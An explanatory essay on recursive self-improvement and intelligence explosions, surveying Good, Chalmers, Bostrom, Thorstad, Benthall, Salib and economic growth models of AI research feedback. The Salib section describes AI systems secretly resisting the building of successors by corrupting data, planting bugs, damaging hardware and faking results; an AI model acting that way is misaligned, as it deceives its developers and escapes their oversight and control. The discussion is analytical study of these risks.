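# Runaway feedback in AI development as a general source of danger

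## What runaway feedback means and what is claimed about it

Runaway feedback in AI development is a hypothetical process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which in turn help more with the next ones, so each round of improvement speeds up later rounds. People who worry about it think it could produce superhuman AI (AI that exceeds the best human experts in most domains) faster than companies, governments or the public could respond. The idea is about sixty years old, but until recently it had little to do with how people built AI. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, report that AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them, and that the leading companies aim to automate AI research itself. Their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and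 people at OpenAI and Anthropic, two of those companies.

Most worries about AI concern a particular disaster, such as the release of an AI-designed virus. The worry about runaway feedback is more general. It is that AI development would be dangerous if it accelerated fast enough, whichever disaster followed.

### Gain, and why nothing runs away for ever

A feedback loop is a process whose output returns as an input, so that a change now affects later changes. A familiar example is a microphone too close to its own loudspeaker. The microphone picks up a faint sound, the amplifier strengthens it, the loudspeaker plays it, and the microphone picks it up again. The gain is the factor by which the sound grows or shrinks on each trip round the loop. After ten trips, a gain of 2 makes the sound about a thousand times stronger, while a gain of one half leaves about a thousandth of it. If the gain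 is above one, any stray noise can grow into a howl that fills the room, even if nobody is speaking, whereas if it is below one, the sound dies away.

A feedback loop can amplify a good deal even when its echoes die away. At a gain of 0.5, a sound and all its echoes add up to twice the original, and at 0.9 they add up to ten times the original. An AI company could likewise get real help from its own models and still be nowhere near an explosion.

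A gain above one doesn't last. An amplifier can put out only so much power, and when the howl reaches that limit, the gain falls to exactly one and the sound stays very loud. In an essay on "leverage points", the places where a small push changes a whole system, the systems analyst Donella Meadows argued that unchecked reinforcing loops are rare because something eventually stops them. An epidemic runs out of people to infect, or people take stronger and stronger steps to avoid infection. Soil erodes down to bedrock, or people stop overgrazing the land. The loop ends either way, but running out of people to infect or soil to erode is much worse. Meadows thought that slowing such a loop usually works better than strengthening whatever opposes it, just as a driver going too fast should slow down rather than call for better brakes.

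In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) applies the same caution to AI. In some mathematical models, capability rises to infinity by a fixed date. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field believes this would happen, and he expects something to stop the process first. But capability might grow by many orders of magnitude before it levels off. So even though growth can't go on for ever, it still matters how high it goes and how long people have before AI reaches that level.

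In AI research, the thing that goes round the loop is an improvement. Suppose that better models make a laboratory's research 10% more productive, that the extra research yields models worth another 12%, and that those yield a further 14.4%. The gain is 1.2 and progress speeds up. Now suppose that the first 10% yields only 6%, and the 6% only 3.6%. The gain is 0.6, and the laboratory ends up a little over a quarter more productive and stays there. (The numbers are invented; economists' growth equations state the threshold more exactly.)

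### Good's argument of 1965

The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic statement of the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", which would leave human intelligence far behind. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers presents this passage as the basic argument for an explosion.

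Good's argument does not support the word "unquestionably". It shows, at most, that the first machine could build a better one, not that the gain would stay above one. If each machine improves on its predecessor by a smaller margin than the last, the process can still level off even though every machine is better than the one before. A 2018 post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) argued that it was very plausible that machine design would show the same diminishing returns as chess, and put the burden of proof on those who predict an explosion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) similarly concludes from economic models that an explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or if the loop meets a bottleneck, an input or task that limits the whole process however fast the rest becomes.

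Good opens his abstract by stating that human survival depends on the early construction of such a machine, so he was not sounding an alarm. He also wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. People who quote him often leave out that condition, though Gizmodo reprinted the full sentence. Whether an explosion would happen and whether it would go well were thus separate questions from the beginning.

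### Loops through software, chips and the economy

AI can help to produce better AI by several routes, and they differ a great deal in how long one trip takes.

In the software loop, AI improves the data, algorithms and code used in AI. An AI system might make the next model cheaper to train, adjust its own internal settings, or rewrite the "harness", the program around a model that lets it use tools. In the chip loop, AI helps to design better chips or better ways of making them, and the chips then train and run better AI. In the economic loop, more capable AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more computing power and data, which make AI more capable again. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the revenue can be a whole country's output or one firm's sales, and they consider the effect self-evidently under way in single firms.

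The software loop is the fastest of these. Chan and colleagues note that a company can use an improved model for research almost at once, whereas better hardware typically has to wait years for manufacturing and construction. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the larger economic loops to be slower. Ord calls the time taken by one trip around the loop the generation time, and argues that writers on the subject have neglected it. In audio feedback, sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel 30 metres from loudspeaker to microphone, so the howl grows in steps of that length, while the steps in AI development may last months or years.

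How often a feedback loop repeats can matter more than how much it adds each time. A loop that increases capability by only 10% every month multiplies it nearly tenfold in two years, far more than a loop that doubles capability once in that time.

The software loop has delays too. Training a leading model can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues, although developers can keep improving a model after its main training run. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, so the software loop depends partly on the chip loop. One of the main open questions about the claim is how much these two constraints would slow software progress.

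This kind of feedback is not new, since better chips have long powered better tools for designing chips. Chan and colleagues argue that the difference now may be how much of the work AI would do. As AI systems take over more research tasks, each advance speeds up more of the next round. They calculate that if research were fully automated, today's pace of efficiency gains would be enough to expand the automated research workforce a hundredfold within months or years. The number of human researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

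### Two terms with several meanings

Writers on this subject disagree partly because they use the same words for different things, most of all "recursive self-improvement". Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), an Associated Press article, reports that some leading AI companies use the term for any contribution AI makes to improving models, while others reserve it for AI that improves models fully autonomously. Ord applies it even to cases in which humans still do almost all the work or the gains soon fade. Cunningham and colleagues found the usage so inconsistent that they built their analysis on another term, "self-sustaining acceleration", which means progress that keeps speeding up with no growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs.

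"Intelligence explosion" has at least two meanings. Chan and colleagues use it for a dramatic AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less. Cunningham and colleagues use it to mean that AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time. If AI made ten years' worth of progress in six months and then leveled off, that would be an explosion by the first definition but not the second. Two experts could therefore agree on every fact and still disagree about whether an explosion took place.

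In what follows, recursive self-improvement means AI systems helping to design better AI systems, which then contribute more, whether the automation is partial or full. An intelligence explosion is the compression of years of AI progress into months or less, and doesn't require progress to become infinite. Self-sustaining acceleration has the meaning Cunningham and colleagues gave it. Acceleration of this kind and an explosion can each occur without the other. A growth rate that rises slowly each year would be self-sustaining acceleration without an explosion, while an explosion would not be self-sustaining if part of the speed-up depended on a growing supply of chips.

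### The claim in three steps

The general claim has three parts, and people who reject it do not all reject the same one.

1. AI-assisted AI research could accelerate sharply.
2. Such an acceleration would be dangerous.
3. People can know that it would be dangerous without knowing which particular scenario would follow.

Sceptics who point to diminishing returns, as the Princeton post does, reject the first step or at least consider it unproven. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Fortune that developers have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next, and that experiments in getting AI models to train new ones had brought minor improvements but no big creative leaps. In the same article Anthony Aguirre, the physicist who heads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, called the pursuit of fully autonomous self-improvement "probably the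 worst idea in the history of humanity". The two are partly talking about different things, since Thickstun is describing existing partial automation and Aguirre is objecting to full automation, which does not exist. Even proponents such as Chan and colleagues write that the productivity gains from automation have not yet reached the level needed for an explosion, though they think newer systems are getting close.

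Someone can accept the first step without accepting the second. Chan and colleagues give three reasons to accept the second: society would have less time to prepare for dangers such as AI-assisted cyber and biological attacks; humans would lose oversight of the research, and perhaps control of the systems; and whoever was ahead could escape the checks that rivals and institutions now provide. They also give reasons for doubt. AI may become superhuman in a few fields long before it does so generally, scientific experiments and supply chains take time however clever the designer, and AI could speed up safety research as well. Cunningham and colleagues describe how the first step could hold without the second. AI might improve quickly at the narrow skill of improving algorithms while the broader abilities that affect the economy lag behind, so that AI development would accelerate but have much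 smaller effects on everyone else.

The third step is the most unusual, and some people who accept the other two object to it. Good hinted at the reasoning behind it when he predicted that ultraintelligent machines would design all later machines and asked, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" If nobody can foresee what the systems will be like, nobody can foresee exactly what will go wrong with them. Proponents of the third step hold that we can still see there is a danger. Critics reply that a danger described so loosely is not yet a threat model.

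The term "threat model" comes from computer security and means an account of what could cause a harm, by what pathway, under what conditions, with what warning signs and what countermeasures. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?* reduces the exercise to four questions: what a team is building, how it could go wrong, how the team will respond, and whether it has done all this well enough. Most modern approaches follow some version of these, according to Shostack + Associates' *The Ultimate Beginner's Guide to Threat Modeling*. For example, someone trying to steal an email password might send the owner a link to a fake login page. This works if the owner doesn't check the address and the account requires only a password. A login from an unfamiliar country is a warning sign, and a physical security key that doesn't work on the wrong site is a countermeasure. If the thief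 instead guesses the password, or finds it in a list stolen from another site, the warning signs and remedies change. A longer password helps against guessing, and using a different password for every site helps against stolen lists.

The statement "thieves are getting faster", by contrast, describes a risk factor, a condition that makes several harms more likely without being a pathway to any of them. It may well be true, and worrying for everyone with an email account, but the owner can't use it to decide whether to buy the key or change the password. Critics of the third step think that runaway feedback is a warning of this sort. Defenders of the step can reply that some precautions don't depend on knowing the pathway. For example, a login code sent to the owner's phone stops both a thief who guessed the password and one who found it in a list.

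## Philosophical arguments for and against an intelligence explosion

Good gave no reason to expect each improvement in machine design to be as large as the last, and philosophers have since argued over whether anyone can give one.

### Chalmers's premises

Chalmers made the best-known attempt to argue for an intelligence explosion in 2010. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter called Chalmers's work the first comprehensive treatment of the idea in a respected philosophy journal. Chalmers's argument uses three levels of machine intelligence. Human-level AI is at least as intelligent as an average person. "AI+" is more intelligent than any person. "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

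1. Human-level AI will exist before long, barring defeaters.
2. Once human-level AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, barring defeaters.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, barring defeaters.
4. So AI++ will exist before too long, barring defeaters.

A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades.

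Chalmers argues that human-level AI is achievable because the brain is a machine that people will eventually be able to emulate. He adds that if blind evolution could produce human intelligence, deliberate design should manage it much faster. The step to AI+ depends on what he calls extendible methods, which are easy to improve once they work. Machine learning is probably extendible, because engineers can refine the learning algorithm and train the system for longer. Human reproduction is not, because getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children.

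The hard step, from AI+ to AI++, depends on the "proportionality thesis" that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each system can design a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, intelligence grows a hundredfold in about 48 generations. If the gains keep shrinking instead, intelligence levels off. Chalmers accepts that such diminishing returns are a serious obstacle, but points out that the thesis only has to hold for one type of system, over enough generations to reach AI++.

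Chalmers's evidence for the thesis is thin. He observes that a fairly small difference in design ability, between Alan Turing and an average person, made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing of importance. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replies that this is a single observation from the very beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries. The example also confuses intelligence with design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries may well have been more intelligent than he was and yet could not have designed a computer. Both criticisms seem right, but they leave the thesis unproven rather than refuted. In a 2012 reply to 26 commentaries on his paper, Chalmers wrote that his case may depend largely on the thesis, and he was mildly disappointed that none of the commentaries had concentrated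 on it.

Someone might object that intelligence isn't a single quantity that can grow by 10%. Chalmers has a good answer, which is that the argument doesn't require it to be. It requires only an ability that amplifies itself, such as programming skill, and another ability that people care about and that rises with it, such as scientific skill. But the argument then also depends on the link between the two abilities, which could fail.

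The argument's premises also don't imply that the climb would be fast. They could all be true even if each of those 48 generations took a year and the climb took about half a century. The claim that years of progress could fit into months needs a separate argument, which Chalmers calls the speed explosion. If computing speed doubles every two years of a designer's working time, and the designers themselves run on computers, then the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the next takes six months, and the whole infinite series fits into four years. This assumes that each doubling takes the same amount of work and that designers never have to wait for hardware to be manufactured.

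### Bostrom's ratio of effort to difficulty

Nick Bostrom, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), put the question in a form that makes pace explicit. The rate at which a system's intelligence improves equals the design effort going into it divided by the difficulty of improving it:

dI/dt = O / R

Here I is intelligence, O is "optimization power", or quality-weighted effort, and R is "recalcitrance", the effort needed to gain one more unit of intelligence. At first, people supply the effort. After what Bostrom calls the crossover, much of it comes from the AI itself and rises as the AI improves, according to the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6*.

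The outcome depends on how the difficulty of improvement, R, changes as the AI gets smarter. If the AI's effort is proportional to its intelligence and the difficulty stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If difficulty falls as intelligence rises, growth is faster than exponential and, in theory, reaches infinity on a particular date. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (Sebastian Benthall, 2015) considers the case where difficulty rises in proportion to intelligence. The extra effort and the extra difficulty cancel out, so intelligence grows linearly, with no explosion.

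In his own illustration, Bostrom assumes that the difficulty of improving an AI falls in inverse proportion to its intelligence. He supposes that its capability has been doubling every 18 months under constant human effort, roughly as computer hardware did. Going from 64 units to 128 then takes no more work than going from 1 to 2, so each added unit takes less work. If the AI then begins contributing to its own improvement, with a contribution that starts out equal to that of its developers and grows with its intelligence, its capability doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in just under 18, and becomes infinite at 18 months exactly. Bostrom did not expect infinite intelligence, but he concluded that a takeoff lasting between minutes and a few years was more likely than a slower one.

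### Thorstad's objections to sustained growth

Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. He disputes the hypothesis that machine intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate until it exceeds the human level by orders of magnitude. He thinks this is an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence, because fast growth so often slows. For example, the world's population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A famous 1960 model extrapolated population growth to infinity in 2026, but the actual figure for that year is a little over eight billion.

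The best reply to Thorstad is that a much weaker hypothesis is enough to justify worry. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025), in *Rebooting the singularity*, separate a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one, and argue that the weak version is nearly as worrying for AI safety and much easier to defend. The claim that years of progress could be compressed into months is also weaker than the one Thorstad targets, since it doesn't require a machine that exceeds us in intelligence as much as we exceed mice. His demand for extraordinary evidence therefore has much less force against it, though his more specific objections still apply.

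**Good ideas become harder to find.** Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easiest fish are caught first. He cites the eighteenfold fall in the productivity of semiconductor research between 1971 and 2014, and argues that the problems themselves become harder, so the difficulty would remain even if machines did the research.

Ideas do get harder to find, but this doesn't settle the matter, because an AI that improves also brings more effort to the next problem. If the first doubling of capability takes 12 months, each doubling takes one and a half times as much work as the last, and the available effort doubles each time, then the second doubling takes 9 months and the third just under 7. Progress speeds up even though each doubling is harder. A commenter on Riley Harris's summary of Thorstad's paper made the same point about standard economic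 growth models, which can accelerate despite strong diminishing returns. Another replied that Thorstad never called diminishing returns decisive, only a reason for doubt that defenders must overcome. That is a fair reading of the paper, but it means the objection depends on whether effort or difficulty grows faster.

An algorithm runs no faster than its slowest part allows. If one-tenth of the work takes as long as before, the whole job runs only ten times faster even when the rest becomes instantaneous. Thorstad concludes that even one such bottleneck would be enough to halt an intelligence explosion.

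His own example doesn't support the word "halt". Research that ran ten times faster would fit five years of progress into six months, which is an explosion by the weaker definition. If half the work couldn't be sped up, though, research could at most double in speed, which nobody would call an explosion. The objection therefore gets stronger as the share of work that can't be sped up grows. Commenters on Harris add that researchers can often work around a shortage, for instance by inventing algorithms that need less data or by using computing power to generate more of it. Such workarounds reduce that share, but they help less with the things Thorstad lists under hardware, such as mining, power generation and the construction of chip factories.

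**Physical and resource limits.** Chips already contain transistors only about ten times as wide as an atom, packing in more of them causes overheating, and a new factory costs billions of dollars. Thorstad expects any route to better AI to meet obstacles like these eventually. Defenders of an intelligence explosion can reply that the obstacles may be far off. Chalmers agrees that physics limits intelligence, but thinks it would be surprising if evolution had stopped close to that limit, and nobody has shown that it did. Better algorithms can also get more out of existing chips. Physical limits therefore rule out infinite growth but leave plenty of room above the human level. If some of that growth requires new factories, though, the limits are a reason to doubt that it will take only days.

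The number of transistors on the best chips grew by a factor of about 33 million, from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Thorstad cites work by Neil Thompson and colleagues on chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration, where exponential growth in computing power produced only linear gains in performance. If intelligence also grows only linearly as hardware grows exponentially, then exponential growth in intelligence would require hardware to grow faster than exponentially.

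Part of this result comes from the choice of scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so a lead of 400 points gives a player odds of roughly ten to one, and a lead of 800 gives roughly a hundred to one. A linear rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in the odds. Chalmers had already noticed that if his argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it almost certainly fails on some rescaled version of that measure. He asked for a measure that fits our intuitions, but this gives little guidance in choosing one.

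A better reply appeals to the amount of research done and doesn't rely on intelligence at all. Twice the computing power can run twice as many copies of an AI researcher, even if no copy is any cleverer. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson assume by default that the AI research workforce grows in proportion to computing power adjusted for better software. A commenter on their announcement objected that identical copies are not like different people with different ideas. Kirk-Giannini asked readers to imagine duplicating Ava, a talented researcher at a leading laboratory. A company that keeps hiring has to settle for weaker candidates, while every duplicate is as good as Ava. The commenter accepted this for a few copies, but thought that a company staffed entirely by Avas would be "a literal groupthink factory". Both were speculating, but this still seems the right question to argue about, because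 the feedback depends on the research that AI systems produce, whatever they would score on a test.

### Bostrom's examples and his reading of history

Thorstad also argues that two of Bostrom's five reasons for expecting low difficulty restate the hypothesis instead of supporting it. One is that a single clever software insight might suddenly produce superintelligence. The other is that AI systems might pass a threshold of general reasoning and then use that reasoning to improve themselves. In Bostrom's defence, both reasons go beyond restatement by describing how difficulty could suddenly fall, but neither comes with evidence that this is likely. A participant in *Superintelligence 6* noted that people could make the same argument about a missing insight for any project.

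Thorstad considers the other three reasons plausible but over-interpreted. Engineers might quickly streamline the first emulation of a human brain, feed an AI the contents of a huge library, or run it on more hardware, but these gains come only once. Participants in *Superintelligence 6* also asked why an AI that could read at superhuman speed would not have read most of the internet on its way to human level. They were right, since developers now train language models on enormous quantities of text from the start and have already obtained much of the gain from reading.

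Thorstad is right that research effort on chips did not stay constant over the history behind Bostrom's 18-month model, and that a doubling of hardware is not a doubling of intelligence. He also says the record suggests that difficulty rises too steeply even for exponential growth. That conclusion depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. An eighteenfold increase in effort over some 21 doublings of chip capacity is only about 15% more effort for each doubling, and the effort needed per additional transistor fell enormously. Difficulty rose only if each doubling of hardware adds the same fixed amount of intelligence. In either case, the history no longer supports Bostrom's numbers, but the chip record alone does not show that the feedback loop would die out.

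### Benthall on prediction and data

Because "intelligence" is vague, Benthall focuses on prediction, which any intelligent agent needs. He models the agent as a Bayesian reasoner, which starts with a prior (a probability for each hypothesis before seeing any evidence) and updates it as data arrive. Such an agent could get better at prediction in four ways. It could calculate its updates more accurately, but only until they are exact. It could calculate faster, up to the limit of its hardware. It could change its prior, but without evidence it would have no intelligent way of choosing a new one. Or it could get better data, which means interacting with the world. Benthall concludes that an agent can't improve very much by rewriting its own code, and that people worried about AI should pay more attention to who controls data and hardware.

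The limits on accuracy and speed do not establish how far today's systems fall short of them, and the distance could be vast. DeepMind's program AlphaZero became far better than any human at chess and Go by playing against itself, with no human games to learn from. It needed no information about the games beyond their rules, and its improvement came from computation.

Benthall's point about data is better, but it applies to a sealed system that can only modify itself. An AI working in a laboratory can run experiments. To test whether a change to a training method helps, it can train a small model and look at the result, which is new data and requires only computing power and time. For research on AI, the shortage of data therefore becomes largely a shortage of computing power, which can still be severe. The argument is stronger in biology or politics, because more computing power does not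 make cells grow or elections happen any faster. Benthall writes that his arguments are not decisive, although his paper's subtitle presents them as a refutation.

### Salib on why an AI might decline to improve itself

These arguments assume that an AI able to improve itself would do so. Chalmers thought a lack of motivation was the most likely thing to prevent an intelligence explosion, and mentioned that AI+ systems might realise that creating successors was against their interests. The law professor Peter Salib developed this idea into a full argument in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024). He accepts the usual case for fearing advanced AI, which is that a capable system can have almost any goal, almost any goal gives it a reason to acquire resources and avoid being switched off, and nobody knows how to reliably give it the goals they intended. Salib observes that an AI about to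 build a more capable AI faces the same risk from it as we do.

If an AI built to make paper clips designs a better AI with a goal that rewards each machine for its own clips, it creates a stronger competitor. It could try to give both systems exactly the same objective, but training doesn't reliably instil the objective the trainer intends. In an experiment Salib describes, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests in a virtual world where keys were scarce. When they moved it to a world with twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting every key, including the useless ones. Similarly, an AI that had acquired the goal of bending metal might produce a successor with the goal of casting it, and the successor might dismantle the original for its steel.

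Salib then thinks through the order in which AI systems would gain three abilities. He thinks seeing this danger is the easiest, improving themselves is harder, and aligning a successor with their own goals is the hardest. Most people can follow the plot of *Terminator 2*, but few can advance machine learning, and no one has solved alignment. He therefore expects the first AI capable of improving itself to see the danger already and hold off on doing so. Salib predicts that progress will level off at around human ability, "at least if AIs have their way".

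That condition matters a great deal when companies direct the research. An AI that writes training code at a company doesn't decide whether the company trains its next model. Salib concedes that people could push AI to superhuman levels themselves, perhaps using narrow AI tools that aren't aware of their own situation. He treats this as a serious danger outside the scope of his argument. It is also much closer to what AI companies are doing now than an AI that rewrites itself on its own initiative. Some improvements also don't create a rival to the existing AI, because code that halves the cost of running a model doesn't change the model's goals.

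AI systems' reluctance to build successors would slow a company down only if they acted on it. They could refuse openly, but then the developer could retrain or replace them. They could also resist in secret, which Salib suggests they could do by corrupting data, planting bugs, damaging hardware and faking results that lead researchers into dead ends. An AI that did this would already be out of its developer's control. Within a company, then, this reluctance would reliably slow development mainly when something else had gone badly wrong. It would matter more if companies let AI systems decide whether to build successors, as well as do the work of building them.

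### What reasoning alone can settle

Chalmers recounts a parody of Good's argument, which a teacher in an audience at Berkeley suggested to him. In the parody, a superteacher is someone whom we teach to surpass every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is part of teaching, so a superteacher could teach even better teachers, and the parody concludes that there would unquestionably be a teaching explosion. The parody has the same form as Good's argument, but no one expects a teaching explosion. Chalmers suggests it fails because we may not be able to train a superteacher, and because a teacher who is 10% better need not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching. These are facts about teachers and brains that can't be inferred from the argument itself.

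Philosophical argument can show that the loop is coherent, but not how strong it is. A series of machines could each design a better one without contradiction, and none of the objections above shows otherwise. In the earlier example, each doubling took one and a half times as much work as the last, and the time per doubling fell from 12 months to 9 and then to under 7. If each doubling took two and a half times as much work as the last, the time per doubling would rise from 12 months to 15 and then to almost 19. In both cases machines go on designing better machines, as Good said they would, and we can find out which case AI research is closer to only by measuring it.

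## Mathematical models of the feedback loop

To measure whether each round of AI progress speeds up the next, researchers need to know which quantities matter. Most have turned to the economics of growth. New ideas help people find more ideas, but people find the easy ones first, leaving harder ones for later, and economists were studying this tension long before AI could do research.

### The standard growth equation

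Many recent models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, and dA/dt is the speed at which it rises. L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant for their individual productivity. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how strongly progress responds to more research labour. It is usually below 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If λ is 0.5, a laboratory needs four times as many researchers to double its speed. The exponent β (beta) measures how fast new ideas get harder to find. The growth rate of technology, (dA/dt)/A, is δ L^λ / A^β. If β is 1 and the workforce stays the same size, the growth rate halves each time technology doubles.

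As long as humans do the research, steady growth therefore requires more and more researchers. Automation changes this. For AI, A usually stands for software efficiency, meaning how much AI work a given amount of computing power can do. Suppose AI systems can do all the research as well as people can, and a company has a fixed amount of compute, C. If its software becomes twice as efficient, it can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so L equals C times A. Putting that into the equation gives:

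dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

The exponent on A has gone up by λ, because better software now means more researchers. The growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β), so the outcome depends on which exponent is larger:

- If λ is smaller than β, the growth rate falls as software improves. Progress fades, although it never stops completely.
- If λ equals β, the growth rate stays the same and progress is exponential.
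- If λ is larger than β, the growth rate keeps rising, and the equation gives infinite efficiency on a definite date. Mathematicians call this a singularity.

The ratio λ/β is called the returns to research effort, or r, and fully automated research accelerates if r is above 1. The earlier example in which doublings took 12 months, then 9, then just under 7 fits this equation. No work was duplicated, so λ was 1. Each doubling took one and a half times as much work as the last, so β was about 0.58 and r was about 1.7. When each doubling instead took two and a half times as much work as the last, r was about 0.76 and the doublings slowed down.

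The letter r has different meanings in different papers. Ord uses it for the whole exponent, 1+λ−β. Both definitions put the threshold at 1, but they usually give different values elsewhere. The case with an r of 1.7 has an r of 1.4 in Ord's notation.

The value of r can be estimated from historical growth rates. If technology grows at a steady rate, the extra researchers must exactly offset the extra difficulty, and r equals the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of research effort. If efficiency grows 6% a year and effort grows 4%, for example, r is 1.5.

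Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, objects that this is not enough. In the standard equation, doubling the workforce speeds up progress by the same proportion whether a company has a thousand researchers or a trillion. Trammell, an economist at the research group Epoch AI, finds this implausible. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in the next ten minutes, because they have to find, make and test improvements in sequence. He therefore adds another quantity, "parallelization technology", which covers the tools for dividing up research, coordinating it and combining the results, such as software that manages a team of AI agents.

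If those tools improve at least as fast as the workforce grows, the standard result still holds. If they improve more slowly, but faster than the technology itself, an explosion still occurs but takes longer. If they improve only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it accelerate indefinitely. So in Trammell's model, an r above 1 is necessary but not sufficient for software alone to explode. He still thinks that automating research will probably produce a technological explosion. AI researchers may also be much easier to coordinate than people, which could bring a large one-time jump in how many can usefully work at once, but he notes that there would still be a limit.

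Ord points out that the equation could instead understate the feedback, because it describes AI becoming cheaper to run, not more intelligent. He therefore calls the result an "efficiency explosion" or, more exactly, a "labour explosion". A company with millions of AI researchers could also have them work on making the next system more intelligent, so he treats the equation as something of a lower bound. That seems reasonable if the additional researchers are useful, which Trammell questions.

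### Adding up the loops

Better software can speed up research in several ways, and the standard equation includes only some of them. Cunningham and colleagues therefore draw AI development as a diagram, with an arrow for each way one quantity affects another. The strength of an arrow is its elasticity, the percentage by which the output changes when the input rises by 1%. They multiply the elasticities along each loop to find its strength, then add up the strengths of the loops. Progress accelerates if the total is above one.

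Suppose that algorithms that are 1% better make AI 0.8% more capable, and AI that is 1% more capable speeds up the discovery of better algorithms by 0.5%. This loop has a strength of 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4. Past discoveries also affect how easily people make new ones, independently of AI. Suppose this second loop also has a strength of 0.4. The total is 0.8, which is below 1, so progress slows. If AI then becomes twice as useful in research, the strength of the first loop doubles to 0.8. The total rises to 1.2, which is above 1, so progress speeds up.

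The standard equation follows the same rule. Its direct loop has a strength of 1−β, its loop through the AI workforce has a strength of λ, and their sum is the exponent 1+λ−β.

The diagram shows where a loop could fail. A loop is strong only if every arrow in it is strong, and an arrow weakens when another input runs short. If better AI can suggest twice as many experiments but the company can't run more than before, the company gains only from choosing better ones. A shortage of human judgement or good training data could have a similar effect. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025) argues that AI's effect on any research field depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them and how severe the bottlenecks are.

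Arrows can also weaken because of AI's success. Suppose that training a model takes two processes, each costing $50 million, and AI can improve only one of them. Halving the cost of that process lowers the total from $100 million to $75 million. Each further halving saves half as much as the one before, so the total never falls below $50 million. The elasticity of overall efficiency equals the improving process's share of the total cost, which drops from a half to a third, a fifth and then a ninth. Cunningham and colleagues call the resulting burst of progress a "growth spurt". They expect such spurts because AI is likely to be much better at some parts of building models than at others. A spurt could still be large enough to matter, particularly if AI started improving the second process before the gains from the first ran out.

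In an extreme case from the appendix to the same paper, better algorithms help only if the company also has enough compute to use them. With compute fixed, capabilities stop improving however good the algorithms become, a limit that the standard equation doesn't include.

Loops can also strengthen one another. Suppose that software that is 1% better speeds up software research by 0.7% and chip research by 0.5%, and that chips that are 1% better speed up chip research by 0.7% and software research by 0.5%. Neither field would accelerate alone, because 0.7 is below one. But if both improve by 1%, research in each field speeds up by 1.2%, and both accelerate. (When the numbers are less symmetrical, the quantity to compare with one is the largest eigenvalue of the table of elasticities.)

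*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) develops a general model of such linked sectors that also includes the economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. In the model, growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic loops together outweigh diminishing returns. In one simulation, fully automating software research and automating just 5% of tasks in other sectors produce a singularity within six years.

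*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column by the same economists, puts the threshold at 13% of tasks automated, if automation is equal in every sector. Automating a task in hardware research contributes about ten times as much towards the threshold as automating one in final goods production, because diminishing returns have historically been much weaker in hardware.

I would not read the 13% as a forecast, and neither do they.

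They reach this result by assuming that tasks only humans can do never hold back the rest, though they think such bottlenecks are important. They also show that automating new tasks quickly enough can make up for the bottlenecks, and that an economy only just past the threshold could take many decades to show explosive growth.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) shows that a group of competing laboratories can pass the threshold together even if none would pass it alone, provided that each one's improvements spread to the others strongly enough. Measurements from inside a single laboratory could therefore miss an acceleration across the whole industry.

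### Generation time and infinite growth

In the standard equation, every improvement feeds back into research instantly, whereas real improvements take time to do so. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* lists the time needed to train each new generation of AI as one of two major obstacles to a software-driven explosion. The other is the limit that fixed compute puts on experiments. Ord works out how such delays affect the mathematics.

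A discrete model replaces the smooth curve with a series of steps. Each trip round the loop raises capability by some amount and takes some length of time, called the generation time. If every trip takes a month, then after ten months capability has risen by ten finite amounts, so it is still finite. Capability remains finite on every date however large the steps are, even if it squares every month.

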